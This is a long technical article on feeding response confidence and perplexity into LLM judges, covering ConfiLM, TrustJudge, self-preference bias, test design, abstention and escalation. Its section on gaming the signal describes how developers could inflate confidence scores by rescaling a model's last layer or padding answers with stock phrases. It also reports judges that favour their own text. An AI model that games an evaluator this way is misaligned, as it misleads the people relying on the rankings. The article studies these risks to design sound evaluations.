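Response 2 gives the wrong date, 30 July, three times. A judge can catch this without a confidence score because the correct date is in the instruction. The response also leaves placeholders such as "[Player Name]" unfilled and breaks off mid-sentence. GPT-4o noted the missing ending but still preferred Response 2 as more thorough and engaging, and the control preferred it for its detail.

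Response 1 has errors too. Its closing notes give the correct date, 29 July 2024, which was a Monday, but its opening sentence puts the match on a Saturday afternoon. It then places the final on a Sunday, when it was actually on Tuesday, 30 July. It also quotes an Australian captain called Bianca McLean, although the instruction contains neither a quotation nor a captain's name.

ConfiLM's explanation was that Response 1 is more informative and accurate and "does not contain factual errors such as incorrect dates". That is false. The paper's main text summarises the explanation as "Response 2 contains incorrect dates", but the full output in the appendix does not state this directly and only describes Response 1 as free of such errors.

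Response 1 may still be the better report, since it has the right date somewhere and is complete. But the example is weak evidence that confidence helps a judge detect invented content. The higher-scoring response got 0.865 despite a wrong weekday, a wrong day for the final and an invented quotation. ConfiLM's explanation is what one would expect from a judge that has learned to call the more confident response accurate without checking it.

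Xie and colleagues instead think that ConfiLM treats low-confidence responses as less reliable, and that this makes its verdicts more accurate. Running ConfiLM again with the two phrases swapped would show whether they caused this verdict. The control's different choice does not show that they did, because two separately trained judges will disagree on some pairs anyway.

### Other explanations for the gain

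Xie and colleagues compared several combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for both judges, and kept the one with the best F1 on the Olympics test set. Researchers usually choose such settings on separate data, because the best of several scores tends to be too high by chance. If six combinations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score would be about 0.025 too high on average.

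This selection inflated both judges' scores, so some of the inflation cancels when the scores are compared, but not all of it if one judge's scores vary more. With standard deviations of 0.03 for ConfiLM and 0.02 for the control, selection alone would give ConfiLM an advantage of about 0.013. Selection affects the comparisons with GPT-4o and the other untrained judges more, because Xie and colleagues did not tune those judges on the test set.

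Sampling error is a larger concern. If ConfiLM and the control disagree on a fifth of the 220 pairs, the gain of 0.039 is 1.3 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because up to six pairs share an instruction and because the usual error bars are unreliable for small test sets, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Position* (2025).

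The gain could also be real but come from confidence being a clue to which model wrote a response. The same four models wrote the training and test responses, and their usual confidence levels differ. On MT-Bench, Internlm2.5's average confidence counts as "Clearly confident", while the other three models' averages count as "Highly confident". If Internlm2.5 also tended to write worse responses, ConfiLM could have learned that "Clearly confident" responses usually lose.

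A judge could achieve the whole gain by voting against Internlm2.5 whenever it appears, without learning anything about whether a particular response is reliable. Internlm2.5 appeared in half of the pairs before the cleaning, and probably in about half afterwards. Suppose it loses 65% of them, and a judge that is normally right 58% of the time adopts this rule. The judge's accuracy would be 65% on those pairs and 58% on the rest, or 61.5% overall, which is close to ConfiLM's score.

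The paper does not report how often each generator won, so the 65% is only an assumption. The printed examples fit the idea, because in all four pairs, including the rugby reports, the response that the paper treats as worse is labelled "Clearly confident". The control could also learn to recognise a weak generator from its style, in which case the confidence lines would add less. But a phrase in a fixed place in the prompt is much easier to learn from than style, especially with only 694 examples.

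Xie and colleagues did not train a judge on shuffled confidence, where each response gets another response's confidence phrase. Such a judge could use the same prompt format and learning rate as ConfiLM, but the phrases would carry no information. If it also scored about 0.62, the gain could not be due to confidence. The paper also does not report a score for ConfiLM with the confidence lines removed from the test prompts, which would have shown how much its verdicts depend on those lines.

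### The case for a real effect

The control is imperfect, but it is the most useful part of the experiment because it separates the effect of confidence from the effect of training. Many studies of trained judges compare the new judge only with untrained ones, which here would have meant attributing the full 0.085 to confidence. Xie and colleagues reported the smaller figure for confidence. They also published the two results that least support their argument, the failure of the numerical version and the lack of any gain on the Alpaca pairs.

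The gain on the Olympics pairs appeared twice, at 0.039 and 0.042. The two comparisons share a test set and most of their training data, so the second adds less evidence than a fresh experiment would. But it required two new training runs, and random variation between runs could easily have erased or reversed a gain of this size. The second gain also owes less to picking the best of several scores if Xie and colleagues kept their earlier settings, as the paper's reference to "the same experimental setup" suggests.

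Training could also plausibly help a judge use a weak signal. The confidence lines improved the untrained Llama3-8B by only 0.009. In debate experiments by Yoffe and colleagues, models only partly used a perfect confidence score given in their prompts, and changing how the models processed the score worked better. Fine-tuning also changes the model, and 694 labelled pairs contain at least some information about how much weight to give a confidence phrase.

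Reward models, which developers use to train other models, score a response by predicting how much people will like it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gave several reward models extra features, such as toxicity, response length and whether the response was a refusal. Accuracy at picking the preferred response of a pair rose by about 7–11%, with toxicity contributing the most. This is further evidence that separate features can help a trained evaluator. But those features describe the text itself, and toxicity directly affects what people prefer, whereas average token probability is only loosely related to quality.

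Training with confidence phrases therefore plausibly gives a small benefit. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the benefit comes from information about individual responses, which a judge would need for generators it has not seen before. The models are also old. A judge that catches more errors by reading the text would need the phrases less, so the gain may not carry over to stronger judges.

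Xie and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2025. No one appears to have independently replicated ConfiLM. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) cite the paper but are about how far to trust a judge's results. Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, also address the judge's uncertainty, replacing its single score with a range that contains the right value at a guaranteed rate.

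Repeating the training would be cheap. All four generators and the base model have open weights, Xie and colleagues say they have released their code and data, and the original training used two GPUs. New human labels would cost more, but a first replication could reuse the existing labels and train each judge many times with different seeds.

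## Using likelihood as a rule outside the judge's prompt

A developer can also keep the confidence scores out of the prompt. The judge reads only the two responses, and a separate formula combines its verdict with the scores. This prevents the judge from misreading a phrase such as "Clearly confident" and lets the developer set exactly how much the scores count.

The simplest rule is a tie-break. If the judge declares a tie, or changes its verdict when the responses swap places, the response with the higher confidence wins. This doesn't change clear verdicts, but it treats a tiny difference in confidence the same as a large one.

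### A logistic rule

A more flexible rule moves every verdict a little, by an amount that depends on the difference in confidence. Let *p* be the judge's probability that response 1 is better, averaged over both orders. Let *d* be the confidence of response 1 minus that of response 2, after standardising each score within its generator. The adjusted probability *P* comes from

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *w* × *d*

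The log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), is 0 when the judge is undecided and positive when the judge favours response 1. The weight *w* sets how much the confidence counts.

Suppose the judge gives response 1 a probability of 0.55, the weight is 0.4, and the difference is −1, meaning response 1 has the lower standardised confidence. The judge's log-odds are 0.20. Adding 0.4 × (−1) gives −0.20, or a probability of about 0.45, so the verdict changes from response 1 to response 2.

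With the same weight and difference, 0.75 becomes 0.67 and 0.90 becomes 0.86. The rule flips only close verdicts, those below about 0.60.

The rule needs a probability from the judge, which is hard to get from the verdict token if the judge reasons first, because the reasoning makes that token almost certain. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) told GPT judges to give a verdict with no explanation, then read the token probabilities. They let open-weight judges reason, sampled 50 judgments of each item and estimated the probabilities from the verdict counts.

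Sampling works even when the judge's provider doesn't release log-probabilities, but it takes many calls to the judge and is imprecise. With 50 samples, an estimated preference of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.07, so the true value may be below 0.5.

### Fitting the weight

The weight of 0.4 is only an illustration. A developer can estimate the right value from pairs in which people have marked the better response, using a slightly more general formula:

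ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *w* × *d*

Here *a* corrects any remaining preference for one position, and *b* corrects a judge that is too sure or too hesitant. The fitting software picks the values of *a*, *b* and *w* that minimise

loss = −Σ ln *P*ᵢ

where *P*ᵢ is the probability that the formula gives to the response people preferred in pair *i*.

Without the correction *b*, the confidence scores would have little effect on an overconfident judge's probabilities. If the judge gives response 1 a probability of 0.95, the confidence difference in the example above lowers it only to 0.93. With *b* = 0.5, the 0.95 first becomes 0.81, and the confidence difference then lowers it to 0.74.

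Maia Polo and colleagues call their version of this model Bridge. They tested it with six judges on two sets of human ratings. For pairwise comparisons, the extra inputs were differences between the two responses in features such as length, sentiment and creativity. They took all 47 features from the text, so Bridge is a precedent for the method but not for using a generator's token probabilities.

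Most of Bridge's improvement came from correcting the judge's own probabilities, which required no extra features and worked with only 20 to 320 labelled examples. A developer who compares the full rule only with the raw judge could attribute to confidence a gain that comes from *a* and *b*. A fair comparison would use the same formula fitted without *w*.

Keeping the formula simple also helps. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared ways to correct the combined scores of several judges, and a two-parameter logistic curve was the most robust default. Some of the more flexible curves memorised the data they were fitted to.

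A fitted weight near zero would mean that confidence adds little once the judge's verdict is known. Confidence might still be related to quality if the judge catches the same errors by reading. A negative weight would mean that people prefer the less confident response more often than the judge's verdict predicts, which could happen in creative writing.

A weight near zero is informative only if the estimate is precise. If *d* has a standard deviation of 1 and the verdicts are moderately uncertain, the standard error of *w* is roughly 1 / √(0.2*n*) for *n* labelled pairs. With 220 pairs, the size of the Olympics test set, it is about 0.15. That is small enough to distinguish a weight of 0.4 from zero, but distinguishing a weight of 0.1 from zero would take about 2,000 pairs.

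Length can also distort the weight on confidence. Maia Polo and colleagues found that people valued longer responses more than each of the six judges did, in both sets of ratings. Longer responses also tend to have a higher average token probability, so confidence could get a positive weight only because it correlates with length. Adding the difference in length to the formula reduces this problem.

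### What TrustJudge does with perplexity

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used likelihood outside the prompt to make verdicts more consistent. A judge can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or by calling A equal to B and B equal to C yet picking a winner between A and C. Most of the contradictions they found involved ties. Their baseline judges each pair in both orders and records a tie whenever the verdicts differ, so it produces many ties that are really disagreements.

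TrustJudge offers two ways to settle such cases, one using perplexity and the other using the judge's verdict probabilities. Both measures come from the judge rather than from the probabilities that the generators assigned to their own responses, so TrustJudge does not test response confidence.

It is also unclear which text the perplexity refers to. Wang and colleagues describe it in three ways:

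- **A response.** The introduction proposes preferring the response whose text has the lower perplexity.
- **An ordering of both responses.** The algorithm computes the perplexity of response 1 followed by response 2, then of the reverse, and takes the result from the order with the lower perplexity.
- **A rationale.** The theoretical section uses the perplexity of the judge's explanation for each possible verdict.

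Scoring each response separately rewards text that is predictable to the judge. Comparing the likelihoods of the two presentation orders seems to choose between the judge's two verdicts, so it matters only when the verdicts differ. Both orders contain the same words, and it is not obvious why the more predictable order should give the better verdict. Scoring the rationales is closer to measuring how easily the judge can defend each verdict.

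The alternative to perplexity is simpler. For each outcome, it adds the judge's probabilities from the two orders and picks the largest total. Suppose the judge makes these two judgments:

| | Response 1 wins | Tie | Response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 shown first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Response 2 shown first | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The baseline would record a tie because the winner changes with the order. Adding the probabilities makes response 1 the winner whichever order comes first.

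The paper's main result is that intransitivity fell from 15.22% to 4.40% with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. These are percentages of five-response groups that contain at least one contradiction, not of individual verdicts. The next table shows the two options separately.

| Judge | Group size | Baseline | Summed probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4 | 7.23% | 1.94% | 2.18% |
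| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 15.22% | 4.40% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 20.26% | 3.79% | 6.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 37.03% | 8.46% | 16.20% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11.70% | 2.83% | 4.48% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 | 14.01% | 6.26% | 4.80% |

The headline drop in contradictions came from using summed probabilities, not perplexity. Perplexity also reduced contradictions a great deal, but it did better than summing only for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper's text gives perplexity's improvement for Llama-3.1-8B as 16.47 percentage points, but that is the figure for summed probabilities (20.26 − 3.79). The improvement with perplexity was 13.70 points.

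A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always prefers the longer response never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always prefers the response with the lower perplexity. Any rule that gives each response a single number and always picks the higher one, or always the lower one, avoids cycles, even if the number has nothing to do with quality.

Accuracy improved much less. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of verdicts that exactly matched the human-checked labels rose from 80.42% to 81.61%. Smaller judges gained more, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 75.67% to 81.68%. But a tie counts as wrong when one response is labeled the winner, so replacing those ties with random picks would also raise the score. These figures are for the summed probabilities, and the paper's tables don't include the accuracy of the perplexity option.

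### Judges already favour text they find likely

A rule that rewards low perplexity may count the same preference twice, because the judge may already favor low-perplexity text. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that LLM judges preferred lower-perplexity summaries. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported the same tendency in judgments of grammar correction and of text generated from data.

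In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri compared this preference with that of human judges. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, measured with the judge's probabilities, and compared how often the judge and the human picked each response.

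Most of the judges favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four of the first six did so more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The gap between judges and people was about as large when another model had written the response, so Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test their explanation on the most biased judge.

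*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the judge's log-odds as the true difference in quality plus a bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but response 1 is more familiar to the judge, which adds 0.3 to its log-odds. The judge gives response 1 a probability of 0.57. If a separate rule then adds another 0.3 for low perplexity, it counts the same familiarity a second time and raises the probability to 0.65.

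The size of this risk depends on how much familiarity affects the judge. Chen and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing each judge's verdicts with the combined verdicts of three other models. A Qwen2.5 judge with 0.5 billion parameters gave its own responses a share of wins 41.7 percentage points higher than the combined verdicts did, while the excess for the 14-billion-parameter version was 2.1 points. Rewriting the compared responses in one style reduced the excess for Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so familiar style may be part of the cause.

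Studies from 2026 found a smaller role for familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese when the perplexity difference was the same.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They measured how often judges marked a requirement as met when the response had failed it. They divided a judge's error rate on its own responses by its error rate on responses from unrelated models. If familiarity explained self-preference, this ratio should be about 1 among responses with similar perplexity.

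Among the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. Much bias remained only in programming, so familiarity did not explain the bias there. Whether the judge recognised its own work made a clearer difference in programming, where the ratio was 1.88 for responses the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for the rest.

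*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that familiarity was not a substantial cause. Changing the author label shifted the judges' scores even when the text stayed the same, which familiarity cannot explain.

The direction of self-preference varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own responses with others that two separate models had rated about equally good. Each model's score was how often it chose its own response in both orders, minus how often it chose a given response in similar pairs by other models. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

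Wataoka and colleagues found that every model they measured had lower average perplexity on its own text. If that also holds for these newer models, we would expect a positive result for all 20 from familiarity alone. The preference for likely text is well documented in older and smaller judges, but its size in current judges still needs to be measured.

### When the generator's confidence adds something new

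A generator's confidence is most likely to repeat the judge's bias when the same model generates and judges the responses. The probabilities then come from the same parameters, so a response that the generator gave a high probability will usually have a high probability under the judge too. Standardising the confidence scores removes the model's average advantage on its own text, but its most predictable responses still benefit.

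Related models carry a similar risk. Pombal and colleagues found that most judges were also too lenient towards other models from their own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Such models probably assign high likelihood to many of the same phrases and some of the same false claims.

The generator's confidence adds information when it reflects uncertainty that the judge does not share and cannot detect in the text. The clearest example is a guessed date that the judge cannot check, provided the confidence score is computed only from the key terms.

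Even unrelated models agree that stock phrases and repeated sentences are likely, so part of any generator's confidence repeats what the judge already likes. With an open-weight judge, a developer can separate the two by adding another term to the formula:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *w* × *d* + *v* × *j*

Here *j* is the difference between the average log-probabilities that the judge assigns to the two responses, and *v* is its weight. If the judge favours familiar text more than people do, *v* should be negative, which offsets some of that extra preference. The weight *w* then measures what the generator's confidence adds beyond the judge's familiarity with the text.

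Separating the effects of the two scores takes more labels when the scores are strongly correlated. If *d* and *j* have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of *w* is more than double what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the developer needs about five times as many labelled pairs for the same precision.

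## Testing whether the signal helps, and comparing it with using the judge's own confidence

Adding confidence lines to a judge's prompt can have effects unrelated to the scores themselves. For example, it makes the prompt longer and may lead the judge to look harder for errors. A good test therefore also gives the judge lines that look the same but carry the wrong information, a control that the ConfiLM experiment lacked.

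### Four prompts and a simple rule

The test has five arms. In four of them a judge compares the same pairs, with different confidence lines in the prompt. For the raccoon pair, the lines would be:

| Arm | Line for the masked-face answer | Line for the answer about eyes |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | none | none |
| True | Highly confident | Clearly confident |
| Shuffled | a line from another pair | a line from another pair |
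| Exchanged | Clearly confident | Highly confident |

The remaining arm uses no judge and always picks the response with the higher score.

Shuffling the confidence lines across all generators removes all their information, while shuffling them among responses by the same generator preserves that generator's usual confidence but not the information about the quality of each response. If a judge does better with the true lines than with lines shuffled within a generator, it is doing more than recognising a weak generator.

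A trained judge needs a separate training run for the shuffled arm. Shuffled lines would mislead a judge trained only on true ones, so the test would overstate how much the true lines help. The exchanged lines should appear only in the test, where they measure how far the trained judge follows them.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True beats no confidence and shuffled, and exchanged does worst | The judge uses the scores, and they help |
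| True and shuffled beat no confidence by the same amount | The extra lines help, but the scores do not |
| True and shuffled both fall below no confidence | The lines distract the judge |
| All four arms give the same verdicts | The judge ignores the lines |
| True falls below no confidence, and exchanged rises above it | People tend to prefer the less confident response |

Suppose a judge is right on 600 of 1,000 pairs without confidence lines, and the true lines move 100 of its verdicts to the more confident response. If that response is the better one in 58 of those pairs, accuracy rises to 61.6%. If the exchanged lines move 100 other verdicts to the less confident response, and the more confident one is again better in 58 of those pairs, accuracy falls to 58.4%. The difference in accuracy between true and exchanged lines is twice the gain over no lines, so about half as many pairs are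 enough to detect it. But this difference shows only that the judge follows an informative signal. Testing whether true lines improve accuracy over no lines requires comparing those two conditions directly.

Swapping the lines changes nothing when both responses have the same phrase, which could be the case for most pairs on ConfiLM's scale. The results should therefore also be reported for only the pairs whose phrases differ.

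The rule without a judge measures how well the scores alone identify the better response. If it is right on only half of the pairs, the scores alone are no better than guessing, and a gain in the true arm is probably due to chance. If the rule is right on 55% of pairs and the judge on 65%, the judge would lose accuracy by following the scores whenever they disagree with its choice, but it could still gain by following them only on close calls.

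### Keeping the comparison fair

In every arm, the judge should compare each pair in both orders, with each confidence line next to its response. Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two orders gives one verdict per pair.

Learning rates, prompt wording and thresholds should be chosen on pairs separate from the test pairs. The split has to be by instruction, because pairs that share an instruction also share responses. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) followed this practice, choosing thresholds on one set of pairs and testing them on another that shared no source question with it. It also fixed the selection rule before any test outcome was examined. The main comparison between arms should likewise be named in advance, because five arms allow many comparisons and some may show a difference by chance. A trained judge also needs several runs per arm with different random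 seeds.

For the error bars, let *d* be 1 if only the judge with true confidence is right on a pair, −1 if only the other judge is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of *d* is the gain in accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for related items:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ *S*²)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and *S* for one instruction is the sum, over its pairs, of each pair's *d* minus the overall average of *d*. The sum in the formula runs over instructions. If the six pairs from one instruction all favour the same judge, *S* is large, so they don't count as six independent successes. Miller found that the grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage.

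### How many pairs the test needs

When two judges agree on a pair, that pair reveals nothing about which is better. The sample size therefore depends on *D*, the share of pairs on which exactly one judge is right, and on *g*, the gain to detect:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *g*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real gain of this size four times out of five. If the judges differ in correctness on 20% of pairs and the gain is 4 percentage points,

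*n* = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.04² ≈ 980

In a sample of that size with exactly this gain, only the better judge would be right on about 118 pairs, and only the other judge on about 78. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a more exact formula that replaces *D* with *D* − *g*², which lowers the required sample to 973 pairs.

| Gain to detect | Judges differ on 10% of pairs | Judges differ on 20% of pairs |
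|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 490 | 980 |
| 8 points | 120 | 250 |

With the 220 Olympics pairs and 20% disagreement, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power is about 8.4 points. A real gain of 4 points, close to what Xie and colleagues reported, would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. A non-significant result on a small set is therefore weak evidence that confidence doesn't help. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives the same warning about its own comparisons on 400 pairs.

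These figures treat the pairs as independent. For related pairs, Kotawala multiplies the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of pairs per instruction and *r* is the correlation of *d* between pairs that share one. With six pairs per instruction and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the test needs about 1,960 pairs from roughly 330 instructions. Using more instructions with fewer pairs each would reduce the total number of labels.

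Common sample-size calculators can give the wrong number here because many assume two independent samples. Kotawala shows that a tempting correction for pairing, applied to the output of three popular tools, gives 515 items when 1,028 are needed.

### How the signal can be gamed or drift

Once confidence affects a ranking, developers have a reason to raise their models' confidence. The easiest way is to lower the sampling temperature, which raises both raw and processed probabilities. Some will lower it just to get steadier results. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

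Even when raw probabilities are recorded, a developer can inflate them by changing the model, for example by rescaling its last layer to double all of its raw scores. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of the top token rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Under greedy decoding the model still writes the same text, but a response made of such steps would move from "Slightly confident" to "Highly confident". Re-scoring the response with the altered model would give the same inflated figure.

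Ordinary training can also sharpen the probabilities without anyone intending it, as instruction tuning appears to have done for Mistral.

Padding is another method. If a 200-token answer has an average probability of 0.78, adding 100 tokens of stock phrases at 0.98 raises the average to 0.85. This changes the label shown to the judge from "Clearly confident" to "Highly confident", although the answer is no better.

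Scores can also change when the server does. A software update might switch from raw to processed probabilities, or a new default might discard more unlikely tokens. A weight or threshold fitted to the old scores may then no longer suit the new ones.

An evaluator can guard against some of this by running open-weight generators on its own servers and saving the settings with each response. It can also re-score a fixed set of old responses after every update. Since the text is the same, a different score points to a change in the model or the software. Standardising scores within each generator removes most of the benefit of uniformly sharper probabilities if the baseline comes from the same version of the model, but it does not stop a developer from padding only some answers. With a closed model, the evaluator has to trust the numbers the provider returns.

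No one appears to have tested these manipulations on a judge that reads response confidence, so their effect on actual rankings is unknown.

### Letting the judge abstain

The judge's confidence in its own verdict is harder to manipulate this way, because the evaluator runs the judge. The evaluator can also use it to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person or a stronger judge, whereas response confidence is meant to change the verdict itself.

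Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a method for this with a guarantee on the error rate. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities that response A is better. If the average is *p*, the uncertainty is

*s* = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.80 when it comes second. The average is 0.85 and the uncertainty is 0.42. If the probabilities are instead 0.98 and 0.02, the judge is almost certain each time but picks whichever response comes first. The average is then 0.50, and the uncertainty is 0.69, the highest possible value.

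The entropy formula ranks pairs the same way as the distance of *p* from 0.5. Any improvement over the ordinary verdict probability therefore comes from averaging over the two response orders.

To set a threshold, SCOPE needs pairs with human labels. It accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping

(errors among accepted verdicts + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ target error rate

With a target error rate of 10%, a threshold that lets through 10 errors must accept at least 110 verdicts, because the calculation adds 1 to the error count as a safety margin for small samples. If no threshold qualifies, the judge abstains on every pair.

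The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can still exceed the target. It also requires future pairs to resemble the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues warn that new kinds of prompts or strategic behaviour by models could weaken the guarantee.

They tested four judges on three sets of 2,000 pairs, using half of each set for calibration and repeating the random split 1,000 times. Without abstaining, the judges were wrong on 12% to 27% of pairs. With a 10% target, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations. The share of pairs accepted varied much more:

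| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

A stricter target can leave little to accept. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 7.2% of pairs and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 1.8%.

The test was also easier than ordinary use in two ways. First, Badshah and colleagues removed pairs that people had called ties. Second, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a random split of 2,000 pairs puts the same questions in both halves. The results therefore don't show that a threshold would hold for new questions.

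### Confident but wrong verdicts

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on the judge's confidence. Four small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Their average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of queries, it was 0.982 for right verdicts and 0.981 for wrong ones, and the largest gap for any model was 0.028. Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of a reliable judgment.

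Those averages leave out the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, 24% to 45% of the total. On about three-quarters of these pairs, the models were more than 95% confident both times. This is a serious failure for a judge that reads each pair once, but SCOPE averages the two orders, which would give these pairs a probability close to 0.5 and flag them as uncertain. When the models gave the same verdict in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. The study is good evidence against relying on confidence from a single order, but much weaker evidence against SCOPE.

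*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, mostly 2024 and 2025 models, on JudgeBench, where each pair has one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one. It measured confidence in three ways: the confidence the judge stated, the agreement among ten repeated verdicts, and the verdict's token probability. GPT-4o was right on only 49.7% of pairs, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39, 47 and 45 percentage points, respectively. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4% of pairs, with a gap of 12 points for stated confidence.

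Some accuracies are far below the 50% expected from guessing, such as Mistral-Nemo's 20.3%. The scoring may have counted a verdict as wrong when it changed with the order of the responses, which would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Abstention can still work despite this gap, because SCOPE sets its threshold from observed errors and doesn't require 90% confidence to mean 90% accuracy. It does need confidence to rank right verdicts above wrong ones.

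That ranking can fail completely when the judge writes its reasoning before the verdict. Qi and colleagues had judges check claims against documents, and more than 99% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so errors tended to have higher confidence than correct verdicts. When they instead looked for contradictions between the written reasoning and the verdict, the AUROC for these judges rose to between 0.56 and 0.70.

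### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer who needs a verdict on every pair can escalate the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi did this by starting with Mistral-7B, then moving to GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. They too found that verdict probabilities overstated agreement with people. They instead prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of different human preferences, and averaged the results. On one set of chat responses, the chain gave verdicts on 79.1% of pairs, and more than 80% of those verdicts matched human preferences. The two cheaper judges handled 88.1% of the pairs that received verdicts.

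Li and colleagues tested the idea with current models. Their first judge was the decision model Jev. If its probability, averaged over both orders, was at least 0.9, they accepted its verdict. Otherwise they used GPT-6 Astra's verdict.

| Test | Jev alone | Jev with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Pairs escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 RewardBench pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
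| 270 JudgeBench pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
| Both sets | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The gain in accuracy is less well established than the saving. The combined gain over GPT-6 is 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.7, and may partly reflect wrong labels. A member of the team checked disputed answers from a sample of RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and the result favoured GPT-6 over Jev more than the original labels did.

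Li and colleagues then ran the method live on 570 pairs from new sources, where Jev alone was right on 76.1%. They used 100 labelled pairs to set a stricter threshold for each source. Escalation matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and cost 75.5% as much as using GPT-6 alone. When the cheap judge is weak, a careful threshold protects accuracy but loses most of the savings.

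A poorly chosen threshold can lower accuracy. One chosen on 96 pairs for a different fallback, GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. Confidence can also be uninformative for a whole type of task. When Jev checked general responses for hallucinations without reference text, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance, so no threshold would have helped.

Escalation cannot correct an error that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive LLM judges on grading criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about half expected if the errors were independent. Escalating from Jev improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

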